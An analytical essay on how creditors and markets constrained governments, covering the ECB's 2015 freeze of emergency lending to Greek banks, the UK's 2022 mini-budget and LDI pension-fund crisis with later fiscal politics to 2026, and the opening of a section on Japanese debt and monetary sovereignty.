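In July 2015 the Greek government accepted a new loan programme on terms much like those it had urged voters to reject in a referendum eight days earlier, when 61% voted no. Bond investors had little to do with this reversal. As in Italy in 2011, the ECB could have relieved the pressure, but Greece needed cash for its banks more than buyers for its bonds. After the government called the referendum, the ECB stopped increasing the emergency lending that supplied this cash, and the government closed the banks. Economists still disagree about whether the ECB was applying its rules or helping Greece's creditors.

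### Who held the debt

In 2012 Greece made its private bondholders, including Greek banks, accept losses of about half the face value of their bonds. This left most of the debt with European governments and the ECB (Vanham, 2015, *How Greece's debt has shifted since the last bailout*).

At the end of March 2015 Greece owed €312.7 billion, or 174.7% of GDP. According to debt-agency figures in To Vima's *Greek public debt 312.7 billion euros* (2015), it owed €183.8 billion of this to euro-area governments and their rescue fund and €21.2 billion to the IMF, while the ECB and national central banks held €27.1 billion in bonds. Together, these official creditors held about three-quarters of the debt. Other bondholders held €39.4 billion, or an eighth. *Here's how much Greece owes to international creditors* (O'Donnell and Saeedy, 2015) puts the official total slightly higher, at €242.8 billion,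 and names Germany as by far the largest creditor.

The government also owed about €15 billion on Treasury bills, which are bonds that mature within a year. According to the World Economic Forum (2015), Greek banks had bought most of them.

Greece was not selling new long-term bonds to private investors in 2015, so higher yields added almost nothing to its interest bill. Its main lenders that year were governments and institutions that could bargain and set terms, so it faced a creditor's threat more than a structural constraint. The claim that bond markets disciplined Greece fits 2010 much better, when private investors stopped lending on affordable terms and the government had to ask for its first rescue.

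Like the investors in the earlier cases, depositors made no demands of the government, but their withdrawals left the banks dependent on the ECB.

### How emergency liquidity assistance works

A bank lends out most of the money its customers deposit. When a customer of a Greek bank takes out banknotes or transfers €10,000 to a bank in Germany, the Greek bank has to pay with central-bank money, which only a central bank can create. It can't call in a thirty-year mortgage to raise the cash, and other banks are reluctant to lend to a bank that is losing deposits. So it borrows from the central bank, pledging loans or securities as collateral.

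Banks in the euro area normally borrow from the central bank through the ECB's regular lending operations, which require collateral with a minimum credit rating. Greek government debt did not meet that minimum, so the ECB had granted a waiver. Vítor Constâncio, the ECB's vice-president, explained the two conditions for a waiver in Draghi and Constâncio (2015), *Introductory statement to the press conference (with Q&A)*. The country had to be in a programme with the EU and the IMF, and the ECB had to judge that the country was credibly complying with it.

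A bank without enough acceptable collateral can ask for emergency liquidity assistance (ELA). Greek banks first did so in August 2011, according to the New Bagehot Project's *Broad-Based Emergency Liquidity*. The process in 2015 worked like this:

1. The bank applied to its national central bank, here the Bank of Greece, which could accept collateral that the ECB's regular operations excluded.
2. The Bank of Greece lent less than the collateral was worth, to protect itself if prices fell. This deduction is the "haircut". With a haircut of 40%, for example, a bank that pledged loans worth €100 million could borrow €60 million, and a rise to 50% would reduce this to €50 million.
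3. The Bank of Greece created the euros and bore any loss.
4. If it planned to lend more than €2 billion, the ECB's Governing Council considered whether the loans would interfere with the tasks of the Eurosystem, which consists of the ECB and the euro area's national central banks. The Bank of Greece could ask the Council to approve lending up to a ceiling for a short period.
5. The Council could restrict the lending by two-thirds of the votes cast.

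These rules come from the ECB's *Procedimientos de provisión urgente de liquidez* (2014), the Spanish version of its published procedures. The Council consists of the ECB's six-member board and the governors of the national central banks, and in 2015 it had 21 votes at any one meeting. If everyone voted, blocking a loan took 14 votes, so eight were enough to protect it. But because each ceiling lasted only a short time, the Bank of Greece had to keep returning for approval.

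In *Grexit* (2015), the economist Charles Wyplosz called the idea that the ECB feared losses on ELA partly incorrect, because any losses would fall on the Bank of Greece and ultimately on the Greek people. That holds as long as Greece stays in the euro and can pay. When a depositor moves €1 million from Athens to Frankfurt, the Bank of Greece owes €1 million more to the rest of the Eurosystem. If Greece left and did not repay that debt, the other central banks would share the loss. By July the Eurosystem's total exposure to Greece was about €130 billion, more than the €120 billion of private deposits still in Greek banks.

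### From the February decision to the July agreement

Alexis Tsipras, leader of the left-wing party Syriza, won the election of 25 January 2015 on a promise to end austerity and renegotiate the debt while keeping the euro. Depositors withdrew €13.3 billion in January, the largest monthly outflow of the crisis. On 4 February the ECB decided to end the waiver for Greek government debt from 11 February. The ECB's *Eligibility of Greek bonds used as collateral in Eurosystem monetary policy operations* (2015) states that the bank did so because it could not assume the review of Greece's programme would end successfully.

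The immediate effect on bank funding was limited. Greek banks had borrowed about €56 billion from the Eurosystem in December, but Merler, in *ECB collateral damages on Greece*, notes that they had pledged few government bonds for it. They had also pledged their own state-guaranteed bonds, but these were due to become ineligible at the end of February anyway. Monokroussos (2015), in *ECB lifts eligibility waiver on debt*, therefore calculated that the decision mainly affected about €9.5 billion of Treasury bills. He was chief market economist at Eurobank, a large Greek bank with an interest in calming depositors, but his reasoning is sound. More importantly, the decision left banks reliant on ELA, which the Council could cap at short notice.

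For several months the Council kept raising the ceiling. Treasury & Risk's *Don't Make Us Do It* (2015) reported that officials made clear as early as February that further support depended on political talks. Early on 27 June, Tsipras called a referendum on the creditors' latest terms and said he would campaign against them. The other euro-area finance ministers refused to extend the existing programme beyond 30 June. On 28 June the Council kept the ceiling where it was, so the banks could not borrow more to meet further withdrawals.

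The table's February ceilings come from Wolff's *Limits to the Greek bank run?*, and the later ones come from BBVA Research's *ECB Watch* (2015).

| 2015 | Event | ELA ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| 12 February | Council approves an increase | €65 billion, from €60 billion |
| 28 June | Council freezes the ceiling | €89 billion |
| 29 June | Government closes the banks and limits cash withdrawals to €60 a day | €89 billion |
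| 30 June | Greece misses a €1.6 billion payment to the IMF, and its programme lapses | €89 billion |
| 5 July | About 61% vote No in the referendum | €89 billion |
| 6 July | Council keeps the freeze and raises haircuts | €89 billion |
| 13 July | Greece and its creditors agree terms for a new programme | €89 billion |
| 16 July | Council approves an increase | €89.9 billion |
| 20 July | Banks reopen, with limits on withdrawals | |

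The July agreement required Greece to raise value-added tax, cut pension costs and transfer state assets to a new fund for sale. Parliament had to pass the first measures before the creditors would begin negotiating the full programme, which they expected to be worth €82 billion to €86 billion. It passed them on the night of 15 July. The next day the finance ministers agreed to bridge loans of €7 billion, according to DW's *ECB raises Greece emergency credit*, and the ECB raised the ceiling on emergency lending.

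The increase was only 1% of the existing ceiling, enough for about a week under the withdrawal limits. Proto Thema's *ECB raises ELA for Greek banks by 900 mln Euros* reported that depositors would be able to withdraw €180 every three days instead of €60 each day, which meant fewer trips to the cash machine but the same total.

### Did the rules require the freeze?

In his memoir *Adults in the Room* (2017), Yanis Varoufakis, Greece's finance minister until 6 July 2015, describes the ECB's power to close the banks as the creditors' main weapon. Mario Draghi, the ECB's president, rejected such criticism, saying that emergency liquidity assistance (ELA) had never been unlimited or unconditional, because banks had to be solvent and provide adequate collateral. He also pointed out that Greek banks lost €8.1 billion of deposits in June while Eurosystem lending to them rose by €10.3 billion. He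 said some people had wanted to cut ELA to zero, which would have destroyed the banking system at once.

Those figures are good evidence against the charge that the ECB caused the run, but they are less useful for judging the freeze, because most of June's lending came before it.

The ECB's published decisions suggest it was exercising judgement rather than applying an automatic rule. It ended the waiver in February, before Greece's programme had lapsed. Constâncio acknowledged this and said the Council had found no credible compliance. Tsipras had been in office for less than two weeks when the Council made its decision. It had grounds for doubt because he had campaigned against the programme, but it was still predicting what his government would do.

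The ECB's *ELA to Greek banks maintained at its current level* (2015), published on 28 June, cited the referendum and the failure to extend the programme. It did not say that any bank was insolvent or short of collateral. On 6 July, the ECB's *ELA to Greek banks maintained* (2015) explained that the state's finances affected the banks' collateral. The next day, according to a report carried by the Bretton Woods Committee, the ECB published a document on when it might object to ELA. One possible ground was that generous lending might encourage "moral hazard", or excessive risk-taking, by banks or "responsible authorities". This gave the Council a written basis for considering how a government behaved, but the wording was so broad that the decision was still left to the Council.

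Draghi's strongest argument was about the banks' future solvency. He accepted that they met the minimum capital ratios at the time, as the ECB's own supervisors had said. But he estimated that claims on the Greek state made up more than half of the largest banks' capital. Much of this was tax credits, which would be worth little if the state could not pay. A government default could therefore cause the banks to fail even if they held few government bonds.

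When the programme ended, Greece also lost access to €10.9 billion set aside for recapitalising or winding down banks, according to the rescue fund's *FAQ on Greece* (2015). The ECB therefore had good reason to link the banks' prospects to the programme.

The Irish economist Karl Whelan calls the claim that the ECB's rules forced it to limit emergency lending "simply untrue". In *The ECB and Financial Assistance Programmes* (Whelan, 2015), a paper for the European Parliament, he argues that doubts about some assets did not show that the banks had suddenly become insolvent. The Bank of Greece could have taken a general claim on all of a bank's assets, as central banks had done before in Ireland and Greece, so its lending need not have depended on the quality of particular bonds. Supervisors later found that the banks needed another €14 billion to withstand a severe downturn, but Whelan attributes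 most of this shortfall to the crisis itself.

Whelan also cites a precedent from November 2010, when Trichet, Draghi's predecessor, wrote to Ireland's finance minister that continued funding for Irish banks depended on Ireland applying for a rescue. Whelan had criticised the ECB's conduct in Ireland, so he was not a neutral observer, but the ECB has since published the letter.

The ECB's later rules partly support Whelan. Under the ECB's *Agreement on emergency liquidity assistance* (2024), a bank counts as solvent if it meets four minimum ratios. Three are the same capital ratios that Draghi said Greek banks met in 2015, and the fourth compares capital with total exposures. A bank that falls short can still qualify if it has a credible prospect of new capital within 24 weeks. If Greek banks also met the fourth ratio, Draghi's doubts about their future would not have made them insolvent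 under this definition. The Council could still object on other grounds, such as the ban on using central-bank money to finance governments.

Whelan thinks the ECB could have prevented the run by promising in January to support solvent banks even if the government defaulted. Euro-area governments could have promised to supply any capital the banks needed. These promises might have reassured people who feared their bank would fail. But many depositors feared that Greece would leave the euro and convert their savings into a weaker currency, and the ECB could not promise that this would never happen. If depositors had kept moving money abroad, unlimited lending would have increased what the rest of the Eurosystem stood to lose. Jens Weidmann, head of the Bundesbank, opposed further increases in emergency lending on 9 July and said support was a matter for governments, according to ForexLive's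 *Buba's Weidmann says central banks have no mandate to safeguard solvency* (2015).

The freeze therefore seems to have been a choice that the rules allowed but did not require. The Council raised the ceiling only after the Greek parliament had voted for the creditors' measures, which also fits the critics' account. Draghi cited that vote and the bridge loans as reasons for the increase. The loans improved the banks' collateral by making a default less likely, so the timing alone does not show that the ECB set out to help the creditors. But the freeze did help them, because Greek ministers knew that the banks could not get more cash without a deal.

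### Default inside the euro, or exit

Greece's budget was close to balance before interest. Wyplosz argued that the government could therefore have kept paying salaries and pensions while defaulting on its old debts, including €6.7 billion of ECB-held bonds due in July and August. It would not have needed new loans until it had negotiated a debt write-down. But this plan depended on the ECB continuing to supply the banks with cash, because bank closures would have damaged trade and tax revenue.

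Varoufakis had planned to respond to bank closures by having the government issue its own euro-denominated IOUs, write down the Greek bonds held by the ECB and take control of the Bank of Greece. He later told the *New Statesman* that he lost a vote on the plan, four to two, in a small group of ministers on the night of the referendum. He resigned the next morning. The plan might have kept payments moving for a while, but it relied on the creditors giving way for fear of a Greek exit, and Wolfgang Schäuble, Germany's finance minister, was by then openly suggesting a temporary exit.

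Leaving the euro would have required a law converting deposits, wages and domestic contracts into a new drachma. New banknotes would have taken months to print and distribute, so people would have had to use IOUs or electronic payments in the meantime. The government would have had to keep limits on withdrawals and transfers abroad, or savers would have moved their remaining euros out before the conversion. The EU treaties also had no procedure for leaving the euro while staying in the EU.

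If Greece had brought back the drachma, the Bank of Greece could have created as much of it as the banks needed without the European Central Bank's approval. A weaker currency would also have helped tourism and exports, as the economist and Syriza MP Costas Lapavitsas argued. But most of Greece's debt was under foreign law, so Greece could not convert it into drachmas through its own legislation. If the drachma had fallen by 40% against the euro and all the debt had stayed in euros, the debt would have risen from 175% of GDP to about 290% before prices adjusted. The government would almost certainly have defaulted. It would also have needed foreign currency to import fuel and medicine just as its official lenders were withdrawing.

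Tsipras had promised to keep the euro and told voters that voting No did not mean leaving it. The day after the summit, he said on television that he did not believe in the agreement but had signed it to avoid a disaster for the country. His choice makes sense if he feared the first months of an exit more than further years of austerity.

It is harder to say whether he was right about the longer term. Joaquín Almunia, a former European commissioner, led an independent evaluation for the rescue fund, the ESM, published as *Lessons from Financial Assistance to Greece* (2020). He concluded that the programmes had prevented a forced exit and protected depositors, but with considerable financial cost and social harm. He thought it plausible that unemployment and emigration would have been worse without them, though nobody can test this. Greek voters could judge the decision in September 2015,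 and they re-elected Tsipras. A breakaway group from Syriza that was prepared to leave the euro won just under 3% of the vote and no seats.

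## Britain in 2022: unfunded tax cuts and pension-fund leverage

Unlike Greece, which could not create the euros its banks needed in 2015, Britain had its own currency and central bank in September 2022. The Bank of England began buying gilts three working days after a sell-off started. Liz Truss's government still withdrew about £32 billion of its £45 billion of annual tax cuts, and she resigned as prime minister less than four weeks after her chancellor announced them. Some of the fall in gilt prices came from pension funds that had borrowed against their gilts and had to sell, whatever they thought of the tax cuts, and economists have since tried to measure how much.

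### From the mini-budget to the resignation

Kwasi Kwarteng, the chancellor, presented what became known as the mini-budget on Friday 23 September. He cancelled a planned rise in corporation tax from 19% to 25%, abolished the 45% top rate of income tax, cut the basic rate from 20% to 19% and reversed a recent increase in national insurance. He did not say how he would pay for these cuts. Inflation was about 10%, and the government had already promised to borrow heavily to hold down energy bills. The Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR), the official forecaster, had offered to prepare a forecast, but Kwarteng went ahead without one.

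The pound fell from about $1.13 to a record low of $1.03 the following Monday, after Kwarteng told the BBC that there was "more to come". The thirty-year gilt yield rose from about 3.8% to just over 5% by 28 September. Wilkins (2024), in *Financial Stability and Monetary Policy*, puts the rise at 130 basis points, three times any previous comparable move, and the resulting fall in price at 24%. Carolyn Wilkins sits on the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, which looks for risks to the whole financial system. She also reports that lenders withdrew about 40% of their mortgage deals because they could no longer work out what to charge.

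| 2022 | Event |
|---|---|
| 22 September | Bank of England raises its main interest rate to 2.25% and confirms that it will start selling gilts in October |
| 23 September | Kwarteng announces the tax cuts |
| 26 September | Pound reaches its record low |
| 28 September | Bank starts buying long-dated gilts and postpones its planned sales |
| 3 October | Kwarteng drops the abolition of the 45% tax rate |
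| 10–11 October | Bank doubles its daily limit and adds index-linked gilts, whose payments rise with inflation |
| 14 October | Truss dismisses Kwarteng and accepts the rise in corporation tax; the Bank's purchases end |
| 17 October | Jeremy Hunt, the new chancellor, scraps most of the remaining tax cuts |
| 20 October | Truss announces her resignation |

Restoring the top rate of income tax raised only about £2 billion a year, compared with roughly £18 billion from the reversal on corporation tax and £12 billion from the measures Hunt scrapped. The largest surviving tax cut was to national insurance. Hunt also shortened the general energy subsidy from two years to six months.

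The sell-off had destroyed Truss's authority, but her own party removed her, and gilt prices were recovering by the time she resigned. The day before, her home secretary had left, and an evening vote on fracking had ended in confusion over whether Conservative MPs were free to oppose the government.

### How pension funds came to borrow against gilts

Many British employers once promised their staff a pension based on salary. The schemes that pay these pensions have debts stretching over decades, and the present value of those debts rises when long-term interest rates fall. Long-dated gilts also gain value when those rates fall, so a scheme that owned enough of them would be protected. But many schemes couldn't afford that many gilts and also hold shares, which they hoped would earn more and close their deficits.

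Liability-driven investment (LDI) offered them a way to do both. A scheme puts some of its money into an LDI fund, which borrows more and buys gilts with the total. The fund borrows mostly through repo, a short-term loan secured on the gilts. Accounting changes in the late 1990s had made companies show pension deficits on their balance sheets, which gave them a reason to want this protection. According to the IMF study *Lessons from the United Kingdom’s Liability-Driven Investment (LDI) Crisis* (Chen and Kemp, 2023), the pension liabilities that schemes hedged this way grew from £400 billion in 2011 to £1.5 trillion in 2020, about two-thirds of British GDP.

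Suppose an LDI fund owns £100 of gilts, paid for with £70 of loans and £30 of a pension scheme's money. If gilt prices fall by 15%, the gilts are worth £85 but the fund still owes £70, so only £15 of the scheme's money is left. The fund began with £3.33 of gilts for every £1 of its own money and now has £5.67. To get back to the old ratio with £15, it can hold only £50 of gilts:

$$15 \times \frac{100}{30} = 50, \qquad 85 - 50 = 35$$

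It therefore sells £35 of gilts and repays half its loans. If many funds do this at once and push prices down by another 5%, the fund loses a further £2.50 and has to sell almost £6 more. In September 2022 the price of thirty-year gilts fell by 24%, which would have left this fund with £6 of its own money before it sold any gilts. Thirty-year index-linked gilts fell by 38%, enough to make it insolvent.

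The pension scheme behind the fund has not become poorer if its pension promises are as sensitive to interest rates as the gilts, because £100 of those promises has also lost £15 of present value. The scheme could prevent the sale by paying £10.50 into the fund, which would restore the old ratio with all £85 of gilts still in place. It may well have that much in shares or corporate bonds. But in September 2022 the funds needed cash by the next morning, and schemes had to sell other assets first, often with their trustees' approval, which Chen and Kemp say usually took one or two weeks.

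The delay was worst in pooled funds, which manage money for many small schemes together, because a manager who needed cash had to ask every scheme in the fund. Pooled funds made up only 10% to 15% of the LDI market, but about 1,800 schemes had invested in them.

The average fund had borrowed less than the one in the example. Its assets were worth less than twice its own capital at the start of September and 2.7 times its capital at the peak of the crisis. Funds typically held enough spare collateral to cover a rise of about 100 basis points in yields, but yields had already been climbing for months, and some schemes had not topped up their reserves.

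In *Lifting the lid on a liquidity crisis*, Henning, Jurkatis and colleagues used regulators' records of individual loans and swaps to estimate how much cash or collateral the funds had to provide. They estimate that lenders and swap counterparties demanded about £66 billion between the mini-budget and the Bank's intervention, about 80% of it related to repo. These lenders were protecting themselves against losses, like the clearing house that raised its margins on Italian bonds in 2011.

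### What the Bank of England bought

By the week of 26 September, traders were telling the Bank that funds needed to sell at least another £50 billion of long-dated gilts quickly, in a market where daily trading averaged £12 billion. If the funds defaulted, the banks that had lent to them would be left with the gilts and might sell those too. On 28 September the Bank offered to buy up to £5 billion of long-dated gilts a day for thirteen working days. The thirty-year yield fell by more than 100 basis points that day.

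The Bank considered lending to the funds but rejected the idea, because the funds needed less debt and a loan would only have replaced one lender with another. It set its prices so that only investors who badly needed cash would want to sell to it. It spent £19.3 billion of a possible £65 billion or more, and by 12 January 2023 it had sold everything it had bought. The Treasury had agreed to cover any loss.

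Some investors expected the Bank to extend the purchases beyond 14 October. Andrew Bailey, its governor, refused and told pension funds to finish adjusting before that date. He worried that open-ended support would spare them the losses on their borrowing. He also had to consider inflation, because the gilt purchases made borrowing cheaper while the Bank was raising interest rates to reduce spending.

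Bandera and Stevens, in *Stable gilts and stable prices*, tested how serious that conflict was. They built a model of the British economy that includes pension schemes and LDI funds, then simulated gilt purchases worth 0.9% of GDP. If the Bank sold the gilts within three to six months, it had to raise its interest rate by only 1 to 5 basis points to offset the effect on inflation. If it kept them for much longer, it had to raise the rate by 20 to 40. The Bank could therefore stop a panic with a very small rate rise, but holding down yields for as long as the government wanted to borrow would have required a larger one, which is an important limit on monetary sovereignty when inflation is already high.

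### Measuring the forced selling

In *An anatomy of the 2022 gilt market crisis* (2023), Gabor Pinter, then at the Bank, identified the sellers. He combined records of almost every trade in gilts, repo and interest-rate swaps from 30 August to 28 October, including the names of the buyers and sellers. LDI managers, pension schemes and insurers sold more than £36 billion of gilts, net of purchases, between 23 September and 14 October. Three firms accounted for over 70% of the group's sales to dealers.

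Pinter also found that borrowing predicted selling. Among firms under pressure to sell, those with 1% more repo borrowing secured on index-linked gilts before the crisis sold about 0.5% more gilts during it. This is consistent with forced selling, because firms that sold simply because they disliked the tax cuts would have less reason to sell in proportion to their earlier borrowing. Hedge funds bought only modest amounts, though they could have bought more gilts and waited for prices to recover. Pinter thinks they were timing their purchases to earn the highest return.

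These data show who sold but not how far prices would have fallen anyway. To estimate the effect of the funds' sales, Pinter, Siriwardane and Walker, in *What caused the LDI crisis?*, used a method called difference-in-differences. They compared price changes in gilts of similar maturity that LDI funds had held in different amounts at the start of September. The mini-budget should have affected these gilts about equally, so any extra fall in the ones LDI funds held most heavily probably came from the funds' own sales. At the worst point the gap was about 7%, around half of the total fall in gilt prices.

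They say the 7% may be a lower bound. The comparison would miss any fall that LDI sales caused in gilts the funds hardly owned, and prices might have fallen further if the Bank had not stepped in. However, the estimate could be too high if the heavily held gilts included more index-linked ones and the budget itself hit those harder, for instance by changing investors' inflation expectations. Their method does not measure the effect of the tax cuts directly, and they attribute the other half to fiscal policy mainly because little else happened that week.

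It took relatively few sales to do this. Henning and colleagues estimate that the funds had sold only about £6 billion of gilts when the Bank intervened, out of £37 billion over the whole episode. Wilkins takes the small amount as a sign that there were few buyers. Dealers and other investors could also see that more sales were coming, so they had good reason to wait for a lower price.

Bandera and Stevens's model supports this explanation. The damage in the model depends on the size of the LDI sector, how much it has borrowed and how easily other investors can buy what it sells. If they can buy freely, forced sales have no effect on prices. The model cannot show how much of the original fall was the government's fault, because Bandera and Stevens take the initial shock as given.

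"Half" is a share of the fall in prices, not of the blame. The funds would not have had to sell that week if yields had not already jumped, and the jump would have been smaller if the funds had not borrowed. Much of the crisis required both the initial jump in yields and the funds' borrowing.

### Truss's defence

Truss gave her account in an essay for the *Sunday Telegraph* in February 2023 and in a memoir, *Ten Years to Save the West* (2024). She accepts some blame but says a powerful "economic establishment" and a lack of political support denied her a realistic chance to carry out her policies. She says officials never warned her or Kwarteng about LDI. She also blames the Bank, which had announced the day before the mini-budget that it planned to sell gilts.

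Truss's complaint that she wasn't warned is partly justified. In 2018 the Financial Policy Committee examined what would happen if interest rates suddenly rose by 100 basis points, and found that pension funds and other non-banks would be only £1.4 billion short of cash. But the exercise left out the pooled funds and assumed that everyone could move money in time. The committee did warn in 2021 and 2022 about borrowing outside the banking system, but nobody in authority seems to have foreseen a crisis of this size. If Truss had known of the risk, she might have introduced the tax cuts more gradually.

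Wilkins argues against blaming the Bank's gilt sales. Investors had widely expected the Bank's announcement, and yields rose by about 20 basis points on 22 September, much as they did in the United States and elsewhere. The much sharper rise came the next day. As a member of a Bank committee, she has an interest in this conclusion, but the timing supports it. The timing doesn't fully prove it, because investors may have cared more about the Bank's sales once they learned how much extra the government planned to borrow, since they would have had to buy the new gilts as well as the Bank's old ones.

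The pound's fall is harder for Truss to explain. LDI funds needed cash in pounds, so a pension scheme that sold American shares to raise it would have had to buy pounds. Forced selling by pension funds therefore cannot explain why the currency fell to a record low. The dollar was rising against most currencies that month, but the pound also fell sharply against the euro. Investors who had no margin calls to meet were selling British assets too.

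Chen and Kemp, drawing on talks with investors and Bank staff, list three worries: whether the government could afford the tax cuts, whether the cuts would raise growth, and how anyone would bring down inflation. The missing OBR forecast made all three worse. Truss has argued that the OBR underestimates how much tax cuts help growth, but even if she is right, investors had no independent estimate to compare with the government's.

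### Would the tax cuts have survived without the borrowing?

If forced selling caused half of the fall in prices, the thirty-year yield would have risen by very roughly 65 basis points without it. That is still more than the 46-point rise in thirty-year Treasury yields in the week when Donald Trump paused his tariffs in 2025, although leveraged funds were selling then too. The government would still have had a bad week, but mortgage lenders might have kept more deals on offer, and the Bank might not have had to act.

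The government made all its reversals after the Bank had intervened. Leverage may therefore no longer have mattered by then, since the Bank had already stopped the spiral. Chen and Kemp lean towards this view, pointing out that yields started rising again on 30 September and came down for good only when the government changed its budget.

But Henning and colleagues found that the funds' sales sped up towards the end of the Bank's programme, once managers knew how much cash their pension schemes could provide. The Bank bought only about half of what the funds sold. So forced selling probably contributed to the second rise in yields too, while Truss was deciding what to do about corporation tax.

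The end date of the Bank's purchases added to the pressure on the government, because from Monday 17 October the Treasury would face the gilt market without the Bank's help. Bailey had addressed his deadline to pension funds and set no conditions for the government, unlike the ECB in its letter to Silvio Berlusconi. Truss gave up the corporation tax cut on the last day of the purchases. Hunt announced his reversals on the next trading day, two weeks before the government had planned to publish its fiscal plan. Gilt prices rose strongly that day and kept their gains. Most of that rise was probably a response to Hunt, though the forced selling had also largely ended.

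The 45% tax rate is a separate case, because the plan to abolish it might well have failed in Parliament even without the market turmoil. Conservative MPs, including the former minister Michael Gove, had said at the party conference that they could not support a tax cut for the highest earners during a squeeze on living standards, though the turmoil encouraged them. Restoring the rate also saved too little money to make a real difference to the public finances.

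Without the borrowing by pension funds, Truss would probably have had weeks rather than days to defend her plan. She could then have published an OBR forecast alongside some spending cuts, and she might have kept part of the corporation tax cut. She probably could not have kept the full £45 billion of tax cuts, because inflation was at 10% and the Bank would have had to raise interest rates further to offset them. The pound offers some support for the view that she might have kept more, since it was back near its pre-budget level in early October, when she had dropped only the top-rate cut.

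*Treading the UK gilt market tightrope*, from the Oxford University Centre for Business Taxation, calls the gilt market an "implicit arbiter" of tax policy. In 2022 gilt prices were a poor guide to what investors thought of the policy, because about half of the fall came from funds selling to meet their debts. Unlike Britain in 1976, which had run short of dollars, a group of pension funds ran short of pounds in 2022. The Bank of England could supply pounds without limit but chose to do so for only thirteen days.

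### Why higher yields caused less panic later

Thirty-year gilts now yield more than they did at the height of the 2022 crisis. They already did on the crisis's third anniversary, when *Why higher bond yields aren't causing a Mini-Budget meltdown* (Khalaf, 2025) discussed why there was no panic. Yields were higher still a year later. *UK 30-year gilt yields hit 28-year high in global selloff* (Milliken, 2026) reports that the thirty-year yield reached 6.036% on 7 October 2026, its highest since January 1998.

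Yields have risen much more slowly this time. They jumped by 13 basis points on 7 October, which was large for one day but only a tenth of the increase in the days after the mini-budget. Pension funds are also better prepared. Regulators now require LDI funds to withstand a rise in yields of at least 250 basis points, and soon after the crisis many could withstand 300 to 400.

Much of the recent increase in gilt yields is also not specific to Britain, because the Iran war and heavy government borrowing raised Treasury yields too. But Britain pays more to borrow than its peers. Chatham House's *Can the UK escape the public debt trap?* (2026) gives ten-year yields on 9 September of 5.2% for Britain, 4.8% for the United States, 3.4% for Germany and 2.9% for Japan.

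John Healey, who became chancellor in July 2026, blames a "Truss penalty" for Britain's high borrowing costs. In a speech in Coventry on 7 September, he said they had been around the G7 average until Liz Truss's budget, according to ABC Money's *Healey Fiscal Discipline Speech Sets Up October Budget Battle* (2026). Investors may well have become quicker to doubt British governments, but *UK exceptionalism on high borrowing costs driven by ‘sticky’ inflation* (2025), from the Resolution Foundation think tank, pointed instead to stubborn inflation and Britain's reliance on foreign investors, who can easily change their minds. It also linked the rise in thirty-year yields to pension funds buying fewer long-dated gilts. The funds would have bought fewer even without Truss, since most salary-based schemes had closed to new members long before 2022.

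### Burnham and the fiscal rules

In September 2025 Andy Burnham, then mayor of Greater Manchester, said in a *New Statesman* interview that Britain had to get beyond being "in hock" to the bond markets. He replaced Keir Starmer as prime minister in July 2026, promising to overturn forty years of economic orthodoxy. By September Healey was saying that he and Burnham were "in lockstep" on meeting the fiscal rules.

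Rachel Reeves, Labour's previous chancellor, had set these rules in her first budget in October 2024. Bruce and Ravikumar explain in *UK's Reeves scrapes home against new fiscal rules, gilts wobble* that taxes must cover day-to-day spending by 2029–30, and a broad measure of public debt must be falling as a share of the economy. Headroom is the amount by which the OBR's forecast beats the target. Reeves left herself only £9.9 billion of headroom against the first rule, and the ten-year yield moved by 13 basis points within hours as investors read the OBR's figures.

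The rules make a rise in yields matter sooner. Before each budget, the OBR records market interest rates over about ten working days (RSM UK, *The Week Ahead*) and uses them to forecast debt interest for years ahead. On 1 September, with the thirty-year yield at 5.89%, a Deutsche Bank economist calculated that current yields would cut headroom from about £26 billion to £13.8 billion (Eastern Eye, *UK borrowing costs hit a 28-year high*, 2026).

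Healey could have changed the rules, as Reeves had when she switched to a different measure of debt. Instead, on 6 October, he met economists from the banks that trade gilts and reaffirmed the rules. His budget of 28 October gave 20 million households £100 each, cut VAT on electricity and raised taxes on banks for fifteen months. He let headroom in 2029–30 fall to £15 billion and said it would recover to £22 billion a year later, according to The Business Times' *UK finance minister vows to keep fiscal position stable through economic storms* (2026).

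Investors hardly reacted to Healey's budget. The ten-year yield fell by two basis points that day and the thirty-year yield by six. An economist quoted by Norman (2026), in *Healey avoids bond market backlash with 'placeholder Budget'*, said the budget had respected the limits on borrowing and Labour's manifesto promises. Deutsche Bank's analysts later estimated that ten-year yields had fallen by almost 25 basis points since the budget, more than in the United States or Germany, even though Britain had raised its planned gilt sales to £250.6 billion (EconoTimes' *UK Gilt Yields Fall More Than Peers After Budget, Deutsche Bank Says* (2026)). Investors' relief that Healey had avoided a surprise could explain some of that fall.

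Kemi Badenoch, the Conservative leader, said that Burnham had promised to end forty years of neoliberalism and "instead we got 4p off gherkins", a reference to lower tariffs on tinned vegetables. She was mocking the gap between his rhetoric and his budget, but unlike Truss, he had not announced a policy and then withdrawn it. He seems to have accepted the limit before testing it, which makes its effect much harder to measure. The war and Labour's manifesto also restricted him, and nobody knows what he would have spent if gilts had yielded 3%.

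The budget also postponed the harder choices. The Irish Times' *‘Steady as she goes’ UK budget fuels talk* (2026) reports that Healey left welfare decisions to a spending review that is unlikely before autumn 2027, and kept Reeves's plan to make the deepest departmental cuts in 2028 and 2029. The Bank of England raised its interest rate to 4% on 5 November and expects inflation to reach about 5% by mid-2027. The ten-year gilt yield was 5.22% on 3 December, according to the German market note *UK-Staatsanleihen* (2026), about 15 basis points above its American equivalent.

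## Japan: high debt in a country's own currency

Japan's central and local governments owed more than 226% of GDP at the end of 2023, up from 89% in 1997. Spain, Ireland and Portugal owed far less in 2010, when investors began demanding much higher yields from them. Yet for decades no sell-off of Japanese bonds forced the government to abandon its policy. The usual explanation is monetary sovereignty. The Belgian economist Paul De Grauwe gave the best-known version of this argument in 2011, during the euro crisis. Japan is hard to use as a test of the argument because it differs from the euro's weaker members in several other ways.

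### De Grauwe's argument

De Grauwe started *The Governance of a Fragile Eurozone* (2011) with a puzzle. Britain owed about 89% of GDP and Spain about 72%, but Spain was paying almost two percentage points more to borrow for ten years. He explained the difference by who issues the currency, in roughly four steps:

1. A euro member borrows in a currency it cannot create, so it cannot guarantee that it will have the cash to repay a maturing bond.
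2. Investors who fear a payment problem, perhaps because of a recession, therefore have a reason to sell early.
3. Their sales raise the country's yields. The sellers also move their euros to safer members such as Germany, which leaves less money in the country to buy its bonds.
4. Higher interest costs and spending cuts deepen the recession and widen the deficit, so default becomes more likely than it was before anyone sold.

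In Britain the process stops at the third step. An investor who sells gilts and wants dollars has to find someone to buy the pounds, so the pound falls but the money stays in British banks. If nobody uses that money to buy gilts, the Bank of England can create more pounds and buy the gilts itself. The guarantee covers how many pounds bondholders receive, but not what those pounds will buy.

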